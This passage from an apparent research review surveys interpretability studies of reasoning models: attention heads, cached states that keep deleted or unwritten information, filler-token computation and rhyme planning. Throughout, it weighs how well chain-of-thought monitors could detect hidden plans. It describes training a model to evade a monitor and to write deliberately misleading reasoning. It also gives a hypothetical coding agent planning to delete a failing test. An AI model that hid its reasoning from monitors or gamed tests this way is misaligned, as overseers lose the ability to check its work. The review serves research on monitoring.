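In an online summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar list six sentences that receiver heads attended to strongly. The model starts the decimal calculation in sentence 20 and introduces a formula for the number of bits in sentence 34. In sentence 42 it refers back to its earlier estimate of 20. It begins rechecking in sentence 46, confirms the calculation in sentence 59 and returns to the conflict in sentence 64. These sentences divide the trace into sensible stages, but the list omits sentence 13, on which the answer depended most.

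Masking showed links between some of the same sentences. Hiding sentence 12, where the model doubted the answer of 20, markedly affected sentence 43, which states the conflicting answer, and the explanation in sentence 66. Hiding sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affected the decision to recheck that value and the later confirmation.

This is one trace, and the researchers call the structure they found tentative. The model had also written down both answers, the doubt and the decimal value, which is everything these links seem to carry. The example shows how a model draws on its written steps over long distances, but a monitor could have followed all of it by reading the text.

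### What happens without the receiver heads?

If reasoning depends on receiver heads, removing them should hurt the model's performance more than removing other heads. The researchers tested this on 32 MATH problems that the model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, running the model 16 times on each. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
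|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. With 256 removed, the gap between the two kinds was about four points, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. *Thought Anchors* reported a significant difference only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's total (p = .02). The difference remained significant after excluding runs that hit the length limit without an answer.

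Even then, most of the drop in accuracy wasn't specific to receiver heads. Removing 512 of them lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, while removing 512 control heads lowered it by 26.8, nearly three-quarters as much. The true difference may be slightly larger, because more than half the heads in some late layers counted as receivers, so the control group had to include a few of them. But with so many heads counted as receivers, the label hardly identifies a special group.

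The model solved about as many problems without 128 of the heads that concentrate most strongly on key sentences, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to control a reasoning model through a handful of heads. Either those heads weren't carrying much that the model needed, or the rest of the model compensated, as in the shorter texts described earlier. The researchers suggest that long traces give a model plenty of chances to compensate and to correct its errors. A monitor that watched only these heads could also miss a plan that reached later steps through other heads.

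A particular piece of information might still depend on a few heads. The experiment measured accuracy on whole problems, which is little evidence either way. The researchers also chose heads by how they distribute attention, without regard to what they read or how it affects the output. Saha Roy's eight heads, by contrast, came from a search for heads that affected one particular decision. Experiments on rhyming verse, covered later, found five heads that carry a planned rhyme.

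In a small informal follow-up, removing receiver heads roughly doubled the measured importance of planning sentences and reduced that of calculation sentences. This provides little evidence either way, because the test covered a single problem with 12 runs, removing random heads also made plans more important, and there was no significant effect in Qwen3-14B.

### Choosing heads by their effect

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, chose heads by their effect on the answer. They gave simple arithmetic word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model without special reasoning training. The example in the prompt showed either worked steps or only the answer. For each token of the written reasoning, they copied one head's output into the run without reasoning, just after "The answer is", and measured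 how far this moved the prediction towards the one the model made after reasoning.

Copying the output of a single head had almost no effect. The researchers therefore grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the three most effective heads for each group, and copied the outputs of all these heads at once. This moved the predictions substantially closer to those of the run with reasoning, whereas substituting random numbers for the outputs did not. Copying outputs from the reasoning on a different problem also helped, though less, so some of what these heads carry must be more general than the numbers and names in one question.

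With written reasoning, the intact model solved 21 of 32 problems. Removing the selected heads reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it to 12.

Another control in the same experiment makes it doubtful that these heads are specific to reasoning. When Dura and colleagues instead removed heads chosen by their response to random activations, the model solved only four problems. That procedure probably finds heads whose disturbance disrupts the model in general. Removing the main group also hurt accuracy on bare sums such as 14 + 312, which involve no written reasoning. The researchers accept that the heads in this group support several functions, including producing numbers and keeping the example problem separate from the real one.

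### Heads that fetch the next item

It is clearer what a head should read when the task requires the model to go through a list in order. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how a toy transformer with two layers and one head per layer does this. One task was parity, in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd (written as 1) or even (written as 0). For the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

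For each new digit, the first head finds the marker at the end of the input. The distance from the marker to the current position shows how many digits the model has already written, and so which input comes next. The second head attends to that input, and the feed-forward network combines it with the running result, which is the last digit the model wrote. Cabannes and colleagues called this arrangement an iteration head. After training a model to copy strings, they retrained only its second feed-forward network on parity, and the model reached 100% accuracy, so both tasks could use the same attention pattern.

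In this toy model, the heads fetch inputs and the running result passes from step to step through the written text, so a monitor could read every intermediate result.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found something similar in full-sized models. They scattered records of city scores through a long passage and asked Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B how many there were. When the models answered without a reasoning trace, certain heads spread their attention over all the records, and the answers were often wrong. With a trace, the models listed the records one by one, and just before each item some heads attended almost entirely to the next record in the passage. In one example with ten records, a head in layer 25 of Qwen3-8B gave the next record about 90% of its total attention to the records.

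Removing these heads often stopped the process. When the researchers removed the top 128 in the Qwen model, about 11% of its heads, failures to list the next record rose by 60 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers raised failures by 10 points. In Gemma, removing six heads raised failures by 80 points, compared with 6.7 for random ones. Gemma may have far fewer heads that can do this job because many of its layers can attend only to nearby text.

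By contrast, removing 128 receiver heads barely affected how well a model solved mathematics problems. The heads in the counting task do one narrow job, and Shan and colleagues knew which text a useful head should attend to at each point. Developers of a monitor for unwanted plans usually wouldn't know that in advance.

These heads mostly read the prompt rather than earlier reasoning. Two further experiments in the same work test more directly how steps connect. In the first, the researchers kept the finished trace fixed and erased internal states just before the model gave its total. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma when they erased the states at the records in the prompt, but fell to 1% and 15% when they erased those at the trace. By that point, the models depended on their own reasoning and no longer needed the records.

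The second experiment changed the internal states of one step without changing its words. The traces listed records without numbering them. After a model listed the third record, for instance, the researchers replaced that item's internal states with those of the fourth. The model would list the fourth record next if it followed the text, but skip to the fifth if it followed the states. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers patched each item with its own states, Qwen skipped ahead in none of 30 trials and Gemma in two of 30. After nearly every successful skip, the model continued from the new position without further intervention.

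So the internal states at one step determined where later steps resumed, even though the text said otherwise. Those states may have held a count or just the identity of the fourth record, and the researchers acknowledge that they contain both kinds of information. The task was also a lookup with a harmless outcome. Still, the experiment shows that editing the states of one step in a reasoning trace can redirect several later steps.

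### Heads that favour essential steps

Reasoning models often repeat themselves and make unnecessary checks. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, looked for attention heads that ignore such steps when the model writes its final solution after the reasoning trace. They tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 300 questions that were easy for the smaller model. Three leading language models labelled each step as essential or redundant, and the researchers kept only the steps all three agreed on.

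Nie and colleagues scored each head by pairing every essential step with every redundant one and counting how often the head attended more, per token, to the essential step. Random choice would score 50%, and most heads did no better. The best head scored 95% in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. They named the high-scoring heads Key-Focus Heads. Combining several of these heads added little, so they used three from each model. In the larger model, all three were in layer 22.

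To check this on harder problems, the researchers deleted the 30% of steps that the best head attended to most, and the model's chance of solving the problem fell. Deleting the 30% it attended to least had little effect. This confirms that the attention scores identify useful steps. They didn't remove the heads themselves, so the test doesn't establish that the model relies on those heads to find the steps.

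They then used the scores in training to encourage redundant steps less and avoid penalising essential ones. The smaller model's traces became about 61% shorter, and its accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points. It also used phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check" far less often.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the finding that receiver heads attend strongly to doubts and self-checks, because Key-Focus Heads seem to rank many of the same kinds of step as dispensable. Differences between the problems could explain this, since rechecking rarely helps on an easy question but led to the right answer on the hexadecimal problem. The timing of the measurements could also explain it. Receiver heads are scored throughout the trace, while the model is still working out what to do, but Nie and colleagues measured attention only once the model was writing up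 the solution, when abandoned attempts no longer matter.

### Are these the same heads?

Only one of these studies directly compares its heads with receiver heads. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back they attend on average. A head that puts half its attention weight on the previous token and half on the token 101 places back has an average distance of 51. They called the 30% of heads with the shortest average distances local and the 30% with the longest global.

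The two groups of heads showed a pattern that the researchers call preplan-and-anchor. At the start of a new phrase, the local heads attend further back than usual, and the model's next-token prediction is less certain. That token or one soon after it is often an anchor, the researchers' term for a token that the global heads keep attending to later. About 53% of anchors fitted this pattern, compared with 37% expected by chance.

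To test whether anchors matter, the researchers replaced a token with another likely candidate and let the model continue. In 87% of trials, changing a token with high attention from the global heads altered the rest of the solution more than changing one with low attention. The average difference was moderate, however. The original and new continuations shared 53% of their distinct content words after a change at an anchor and 63% after a change elsewhere. Because the researchers changed the written token, the experiment tests the word's importance but does not show which heads passed it on.

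When Li and colleagues identified receiver heads in the same model, 61% of the tokens that stood out in those heads' attention also stood out in the global heads' attention, compared with 22% by chance. This overlap doesn't show that the two groups contain the same heads, because in *Thought Anchors* even random pairs of heads overlapped considerably in which sentences they attended to. Nearly a third of all heads counted as global, so the group probably includes many receiver heads and a large number of others.

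No comparison exists for the remaining groups. The heads come from different models, and head numbers don't correspond across models. The selection rules also select for different behaviour. A head that moves steadily down a list, as in the counting task, spreads its attention over many items, so it may not qualify as a receiver head, which has to keep returning to the same few sentences. Key-Focus Heads could overlap with receiver heads, since both tend to be in the later part of Qwen-based models, but the findings about self-checks appear to conflict, which is a reason to doubt the overlap.

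The studies agree more about which parts of a reasoning trace receive long-distance attention than about which heads attend to them. Several found that a few places in a trace receive much of this attention, and that changing or deleting the text there affects what follows more than changes elsewhere. Monitoring those places takes fairly little extra computation. Fast inference software normally discards attention weights, so Li and colleagues had to run the finished text through the model again to recover them, but this added only 2% to 3% to the time of each training step. The weights show only which places the model attends to, so a developer would still have to find out what the internal states there contain.

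## Does the KV cache carry information that the written text leaves out?

A model's cached states can hold information that the visible text lacks, either because the software has deleted the text that contained it or because the model worked it out without writing it down. A monitor that reads the whole trace can catch deleted text but not unwritten results. The most direct experiments on reasoning traces concern deleted text and used a system that Microsoft Research built to save memory.

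### Keeping the summary and deleting the reasoning

Long traces use a lot of memory because the software stores keys and values for every token. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks. After each block the model writes a short summary, called a memento, and the software deletes the block's keys and values. From then on, the model can attend only to the problem, the summaries so far and the block it is writing.

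In one example, Qwen3-32B has to find all the evenly spaced sequences of integers that start at 4 and include both 24 and 34. In the first block, the model works through the conditions in ordinary sentences. The block's summary contains the formula for the terms, the condition that the spacing must divide both 20 and 30, and the candidates 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model continues from this summary and can no longer attend to the block's original sentences.

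The researchers used other language models to divide 228,000 existing traces into blocks and summarise each one. The blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and the summaries 194. They trained their reasoning models on 31,000 of these traces, first with everything visible and then with each block hidden once its summary was complete. In three of the four models, this cut the cache's peak size by half to two-thirds. It also lowered accuracy somewhat. On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-8B scored 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for a version trained on the same traces without the summaries. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised the summarising model's score to 64.9%.

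The model writes each summary while the block is still in the cache, so the keys and values stored for the summary's tokens can contain information from the block. The software keeps these keys and values when it deletes the block. The model can therefore use them, as well as the summary's words, when it generates later tokens.

### Rebuilding the summary's states

To test whether those states matter, Kontonis and colleagues ran the same trained Qwen3-8B model on AIME 2024 in two ways. One was the normal procedure. In the other, which they call a restart, they rebuilt the summaries' states after every block:

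1. The model writes a block and its summary as usual, with the block visible.
2. The software discards the entire cache.
3. The software runs the problem and all the summaries so far through the model again, without the blocks. Every summary token gets new keys and values.
4. The model starts its next block from this new cache.

A restart doesn't change the summaries that the model has already written, yet accuracy fell from 66.1% in the normal condition to 50.8% with restarts. The researchers ran each of the 30 problems 64 times in the normal condition and eight times with restarts. The 240 runs with restarts give a sampling error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point drop.

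The drop combines the effects of several restarts, since mathematics traces in the training data typically had about nine blocks. After the first restart, the model writes its next block from different states, so the wording of the two runs can diverge.

Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the summaries' states carry significant information from the deleted blocks. But during training, the model had always computed a summary's states with the corresponding block visible, so the rebuilt states in the test were unfamiliar. As with other interventions on internal states, that unfamiliarity could itself have caused some of the 15-point drop. A fairer test would compare this model with one trained from the beginning on restarts. Other developers have trained models to continue from text summaries alone, so models can adapt to this at least partly. Kontonis and colleagues didn't train such a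 model, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from lost information.

Recomputing states can also help. Zhou and colleagues gave models a prompt containing an outdated record and a note derived from it, hid the record, and asked about the current situation. A Llama model scored 18 percentage points higher when they also recomputed the later states than when they only hid the record, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 32 points. Two Qwen models answered every question correctly either way. Leftover information may help a model while the removed text is still relevant, but mislead it once that text is out of date.

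### Recovering a passcode from a deleted block

Kontonis and colleagues ran a second test to find out what the summaries' states contain. They took traces that the models had already written for AIME 2025 problems and inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block. They then ran each trace through the model, hiding each block once the model had processed its summary. Because the summaries already existed, none mentioned the passcode.

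The researchers trained a probe to predict the five digits from the keys and values at a summary's tokens. They used 15,000 samples for each model and tested the probe only on passcodes that weren't in its training data. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Cached states that the probe read | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the first block, before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
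| Summary of the second block, which contained the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Summary of the third block, after the deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The first row is a control, since tokens attend only backwards and a summary that comes before the passcode can't contain it. The probe did no better than guessing there. For the third summary, the passcode's block was already hidden, so any trace of the digits must have passed through the second summary's states, either directly or through the third block.

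These scores are for single digits. If the errors on the five digits were independent, the smaller model's second summary would give the whole passcode about 12% of the time, and its third summary about once in 740 attempts. The information fades quickly, at least for random digits unrelated to the problem.

The early layers held almost none of the signal in the third summary. In Qwen3-8B, the probe got 10.8% of digits right from the fourth layer and 26.5% from the last. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 12.8% and 22.4%. For the second summary, which could attend to the passcode directly, the probe got more than 50% right even from the fourth layer. This fits the rule that information in the cache must move up at least one layer each time it passes to a new token, so a longer route leaves less of it in the low layers.

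The researchers repeated the test with a four-layer toy transformer. The probe got 26.2% of digits right from the first summary that couldn't attend to the digits and 21.4% from the next, and it was still above chance several blocks later. During training, the toy model's task accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, but the amount of leaked information stayed about the same. Kontonis and colleagues infer that the leak comes from the architecture and that models don't have to learn it.

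The probe can't show whether the model used any of this information, and the passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics. The restart test measured an effect on the model's answers but didn't identify which information caused it.

### The passcode was in the text

Neither test shows that the cache held anything the model had never written. The passcode appeared in the second block, where anyone with the complete trace could read it. The model had probably also written down much of what it lost in the restarts, such as formulas, special cases and failed attempts that the summaries omitted. The summaries' cached states might also have contained conclusions the model hadn't written down, but the restart removed both kinds of information.

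This difference determines which monitors would work for the coding agent described earlier. Suppose the agent writes "the simplest fix is to remove this test" in one block, and summarises the block as "found the failing test; next, edit the test file". The software then deletes the block, but the plan may remain in the summary's states and influence what the agent does next. A monitor that reads only the summaries would miss the plan, while one that reads each block as the agent writes it would catch it. A developer who uses this kind of compression should therefore monitor or save the blocks before deleting them.

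If the agent never puts the plan into words, saving the blocks won't help. To study that case, researchers need text they know doesn't contain the information.

### Computing over meaningless tokens

Researchers can test this with filler tokens, which are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, inserted between the question and the answer. The model must answer without written reasoning. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular one. If the model answers more accurately than it does without the filler, it may be using the extra token positions to compute something. The tokens still determine the KV cache, so any result stored there follows from the question, but no one can read that result in the text.

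*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, notes that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) that filler raised the accuracy of a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers and the word "pause" repeated. The three tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, working out nested arithmetic expressions, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Most of the models were already nearly perfect at counting variables, so the main comparison covers the other two.

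In their summary, the researchers report gains of up to 13 percentage points. With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic but only one on multiplication, where it already scored 96%. None of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on arithmetic, though several gained between three and seven on multiplication.

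A much larger gain in the comparison, 30 points on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, isn't reliable. The researchers discarded outputs in which a model wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to. Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time when asked to produce counting filler, and the few remaining outputs were probably on easier problems. With Opus 4.5, the researchers could prevent this by supplying the start of the answer.

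The effect depends a lot on the filler. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5 but didn't help Qwen3-235B in the same comparison. Using animal names as filler cut another Qwen model's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Filler can therefore change how a model approaches a task as well as how much it can compute.

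Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow an extra rule while it multiplies. The system prompt told the model to answer "N/A" whenever the true product was odd. Opus 4.5 did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and was as accurate on the other problems as it was without the rule. Filler didn't significantly help it follow two harder rules. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the easy rule, but its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. The researchers call the rule a hidden goal, although anyone who could read the system prompt would see it. The rule was also very simple, since a product is odd only when both numbers are. The experiment shows that a model can do a little extra work without writing it down, but the researchers don't claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic case.

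### What the filler positions contain

Baherwani and colleagues studied how filler helps Qwen3-235B count variables. Filler made of animal names helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. The researchers copied the internal states at all the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered.

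Copying the states at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference. Recovery fell to 54% at layer 50 and 40% at layer 60, and was slightly negative from layer 70 on. Copying the states at a single position recovered nothing.

The high recovery in the first few layers is nearly inevitable, because replacing all the filler's states there is almost the same as replacing the words. The decline is more informative, because copying states into layer 70 changes only what later tokens can read above that layer, and this no longer helps. So the benefit must reach the answer through cached states in the lower and middle layers. The researchers caution that the early states might only steer later computation, without containing useful results.

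They also trained probes to predict the correct answer from the average state across the filler, where guessing would score 20%. At layer 75, the probe scored 70.0% with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers. It scored 56.0% without filler, so a good deal of information about the answer was already available, and only the helpful filler, animal names, added to it.

### When the filler can't attend to the question

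If filler helps because the model works on the problem at the filler positions, blocking the filler from attending to the problem should remove the gain. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B on multiplication. Without worked examples, accuracy rose from 57.3% with no filler to 60.9% with counting filler. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%.

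The model can't have been multiplying the numbers at positions that had no access to them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may shift the positions of later tokens or change how attention is distributed. The result also held with ten worked examples and random numbers as filler. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.0%, and was 67.5% when the researchers hid only the question from the filler.

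Better accuracy with filler is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning. These masking tests used multiplication, while the patching and probing used variable counting, so the filler may well have held problem-specific results in one task but not the other. To show that filler holds such results in a given task, a researcher has to find a specific unwritten result at the filler positions and show that changing the states there changes the answer.

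### Numbers that appear nowhere in the text

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) comes closest to doing this. It tests two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, on questions with a known intermediate result. In one, the model has to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. It must recall 35 to reach 128, but 35 appears in neither the question nor the answer. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on such questions, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, where the model has to compute the intermediate value.

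The researchers looked for these values with the logit lens, which passes an internal state through the model's final output step as if it came from the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens roughly indicate what the state represents. On questions about the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, the first number was most visible at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still visible but the sum was missing.

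They then tested whether the states at the dots affect the answer. Suppose one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another asks the same about Elizabeth I, who died at 69. They would copy the keys and values at the dots from the Elizabeth run into the Mozart run and change nothing else. If the answer depends on what those states contain, the model should now rank 162 higher. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th place among the model's predicted tokens, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time.

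On the equations, the same procedure moved the other question's answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases, usually to a third number. Only 6.4% of the answers matched the other question's.

The copied tokens were identical dots, so the effect must have come from information that the text at those positions didn't state. The transplant alone can't show whether the dots carried the number 69 or only the name Elizabeth I, which the model later used to look up her age. A further experiment on the atomic numbers makes it more likely that the dots carried the number itself. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens often showed the first number produced 93% of the full effect, while copying the other 41 had little effect. However, the element's name could still have been stored at the same 12 positions.

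Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the unwritten values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler and used another language model to guess what the first had been computing. The best judge model identified the right values for 82% to 94% of the questions that the first model had answered correctly, depending on the task and model.

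This is good evidence that a model can hold and use specific results it never writes, and that people with access to its internals can sometimes read them. The results were numbers and names, each with an obvious word to look for. Brauer and colleagues say that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find because it may not correspond to any single token. They also say that their tasks gave the models no reason to hide anything.

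### Hiding reasoning inside ordinary text

Long rows of dots in a model's reasoning would attract attention. A monitor would find it harder to detect a model that writes sensible reasoning about one problem while using the same tokens to work on another. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to do this and largely failed.

The researchers tested whether the model's trace for one question could carry useful work on another. They gave the model two questions at once from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it wrote a trace for each question and then both answers. After training, they removed the first trace or replaced it with random tokens, and checked whether the second answer got worse.

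In one version, the model earned a reward for answering the second question correctly, and lost some of it if OpenAI's GPT-4o found material about that question in the first trace. The trained model wrote a nearly empty first trace and got 96.5% of the second questions right. Removing the first trace lowered this to 94.4%. Replacing it with a single random token restored the full score, so the model needed some token in that place, but not the trace's content.

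In another version, the researchers subtracted a penalty equal to the second trace's share of the total length. With two traces of 100 tokens each, the penalty is 0.5, and lengthening the first to 900 tokens lowers it to 0.1. The model could have reduced the penalty by moving its work on the second question into the first trace. Once the researchers added a monitor, the model instead padded the first trace with lengthy reasoning about the first question. Removing this padded trace didn't affect the second answer, but removing the second trace did.

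The researchers had more success on single questions when they instead rewarded the model for answering correctly while writing a trace that would lead an untrained copy to the wrong answer. The model learned to write the right answer early, add "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then gave the earlier answer as its final one, apparently using the cue word to find it. Sometimes it falsely wrote that it did not have enough information. These traces are misleading, but a reader who knows the pattern can find the correct answer in plain words.

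Training didn't improve the model's use of filler either. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, Qwen3-235B scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, not a significant difference over 10,000 problems. Training it to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5 also gave no benefit beyond a general improvement at the task.

The negative result is reassuring about what this kind of training produces by default, but it is weak evidence about what models can do. It comes from one model, which had shown little benefit from filler to begin with. The problems were easy for the model, and it could earn each reward in a simpler way than by hiding its reasoning. With the GPT-4o monitor, for example, it could work on the second question openly in the second trace.

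Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 reason normally, writing out its steps on the systems of equations, and applied the logit lens to 500 examples. On this task, at least, each intermediate value became visible only just before the model wrote it, whereas with filler the values were spread over the dots.

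## Where is a plan stored, and what carries it forward?

Researchers have found that a model's internal states can hold numbers that don't appear in its text. A plan is harder to identify, because it concerns text the model hasn't written yet. Most experiments on this use rhyming couplets. The end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first, so researchers know where a planned word would appear and roughly how it would sound. The model could choose that word before starting the second line, or start writing and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end. The finished couplet could look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which happened.

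Researchers are looking for a planning site, meaning a token position and layer whose internal state causally determines output the model has not yet written.

### A rhyme word at the line break

The best-known example is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

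To see inside the model, the researchers trained a second network to approximate Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, which are units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the plan had influenced the middle of the line as well as its last word. Suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green" made the line likely to end in "green", but only when they did this at the line break.

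They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, sometimes breaking the rhyme. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model, Haiku, may not always plan, or their features may not cover every planned word. They say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from the successful cases.

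In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to turn the description back into a state. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", then steered Opus at that token using the difference between the states reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but this worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at a layer they didn't edit. Opus's original line also matched,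 word for word, the one published for Haiku a year earlier, so Opus may have been recalling it from training data.

### Readable in many models, used in one

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the model's internal state at a single token, then tested the probes on 200 more couplets.

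The predicted rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but on couplets the line-break probes did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also outperformed probes at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was indistinguishable from zero.

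To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui patched internal states between prompts that differed in one word. For example, one first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the other ended in "fear". Both prompts began the second line with "and hoped that". The researchers copied the state at one token and layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. When the patch worked, the model wrote something like "and hoped that someone would appear".

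In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word of the first line often changed the rhyme, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, the line-break patch produced the substituted rhyme in 63% of samples (uncertainty range 48% to 78%).

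Until about layer 30, attention heads at the line break are still copying the rhyme from the last word, so changing that word's state also changes the copy. After that, the line break has its own copy, and later tokens mostly rely on it.

The 63% is a rough figure, because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The contrast with the other models is much clearer. When they patched every layer of the line break at once, the rhyme changed in 67% of samples from Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% from any other model. The steering experiments, which used far more data, showed the same difference between Gemma-3-27B and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

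A plan that can be read from a model's state therefore isn't necessarily the one the model uses. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, yet replacing that state leaves the rhyme unchanged. The state may only hold a record of the rhyme, obtained by attending to the word before the line break, while the model later attends to that word directly. The record could still serve as a backup if the word were unavailable, but the patching experiment couldn't detect this because it left the word in place.

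### Five heads that carry the rhyme to the line break

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that copy the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching the output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by their attention weight from the line break to the last word. Three heads had weights close to 1: head 4 in layer 30 (about 0.99) and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 (0.97 and 0.95).

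Patching those three heads together still did almost nothing. Patching the top five, which added head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28, produced the substituted rhyme in 46% of samples, nearly three-quarters of the effect of replacing the whole state.

The researchers then used path patching to isolate the route from the last word through these heads:

1. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced, and recorded the outputs of the five heads at the line break.
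2. They ran the original prompt again, unaltered except that they inserted the recorded outputs at the line break.

This produced the substituted rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the full effect. Random sets of heads had no effect. In a separate test, patching the feed-forward layers at the line break also had no effect.

The stricter test gave a higher figure than the looser one, which is probably noise from having so few prompts. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 heads the rate fell to 32%. There is good evidence that these five heads matter together, but the 90% figure is imprecise, and Ma and Rui don't know whether other rhymes would involve the same heads.

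A researcher who tested the attention heads only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Perhaps the unpatched heads were still passing along enough information about the original rhyme to override the substitute. A search for the heads behind an unwanted plan could run into the same problem, with far more combinations to try.

### From the line break to the end of the line

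Those five heads bring the rhyme to the line break, but other heads must carry it into the second line. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used steering to look for heads of this second kind in another Google model, Gemma-2-9B. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they subtracted the average state for first lines ending in "-ick" from the average for lines ending in "-ain". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's state at a single token.

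After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model had begun its second line with "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, it preferred to end with "every trick". With steering at the line break, it preferred "sun and rain". The researchers measured this preference as the difference between the logits for "sun" and "every", which rose from −2.6 to 5.48. They then copied the outputs of just two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, from the steered run into the unsteered one. This raised the difference to 4.61, which recovers

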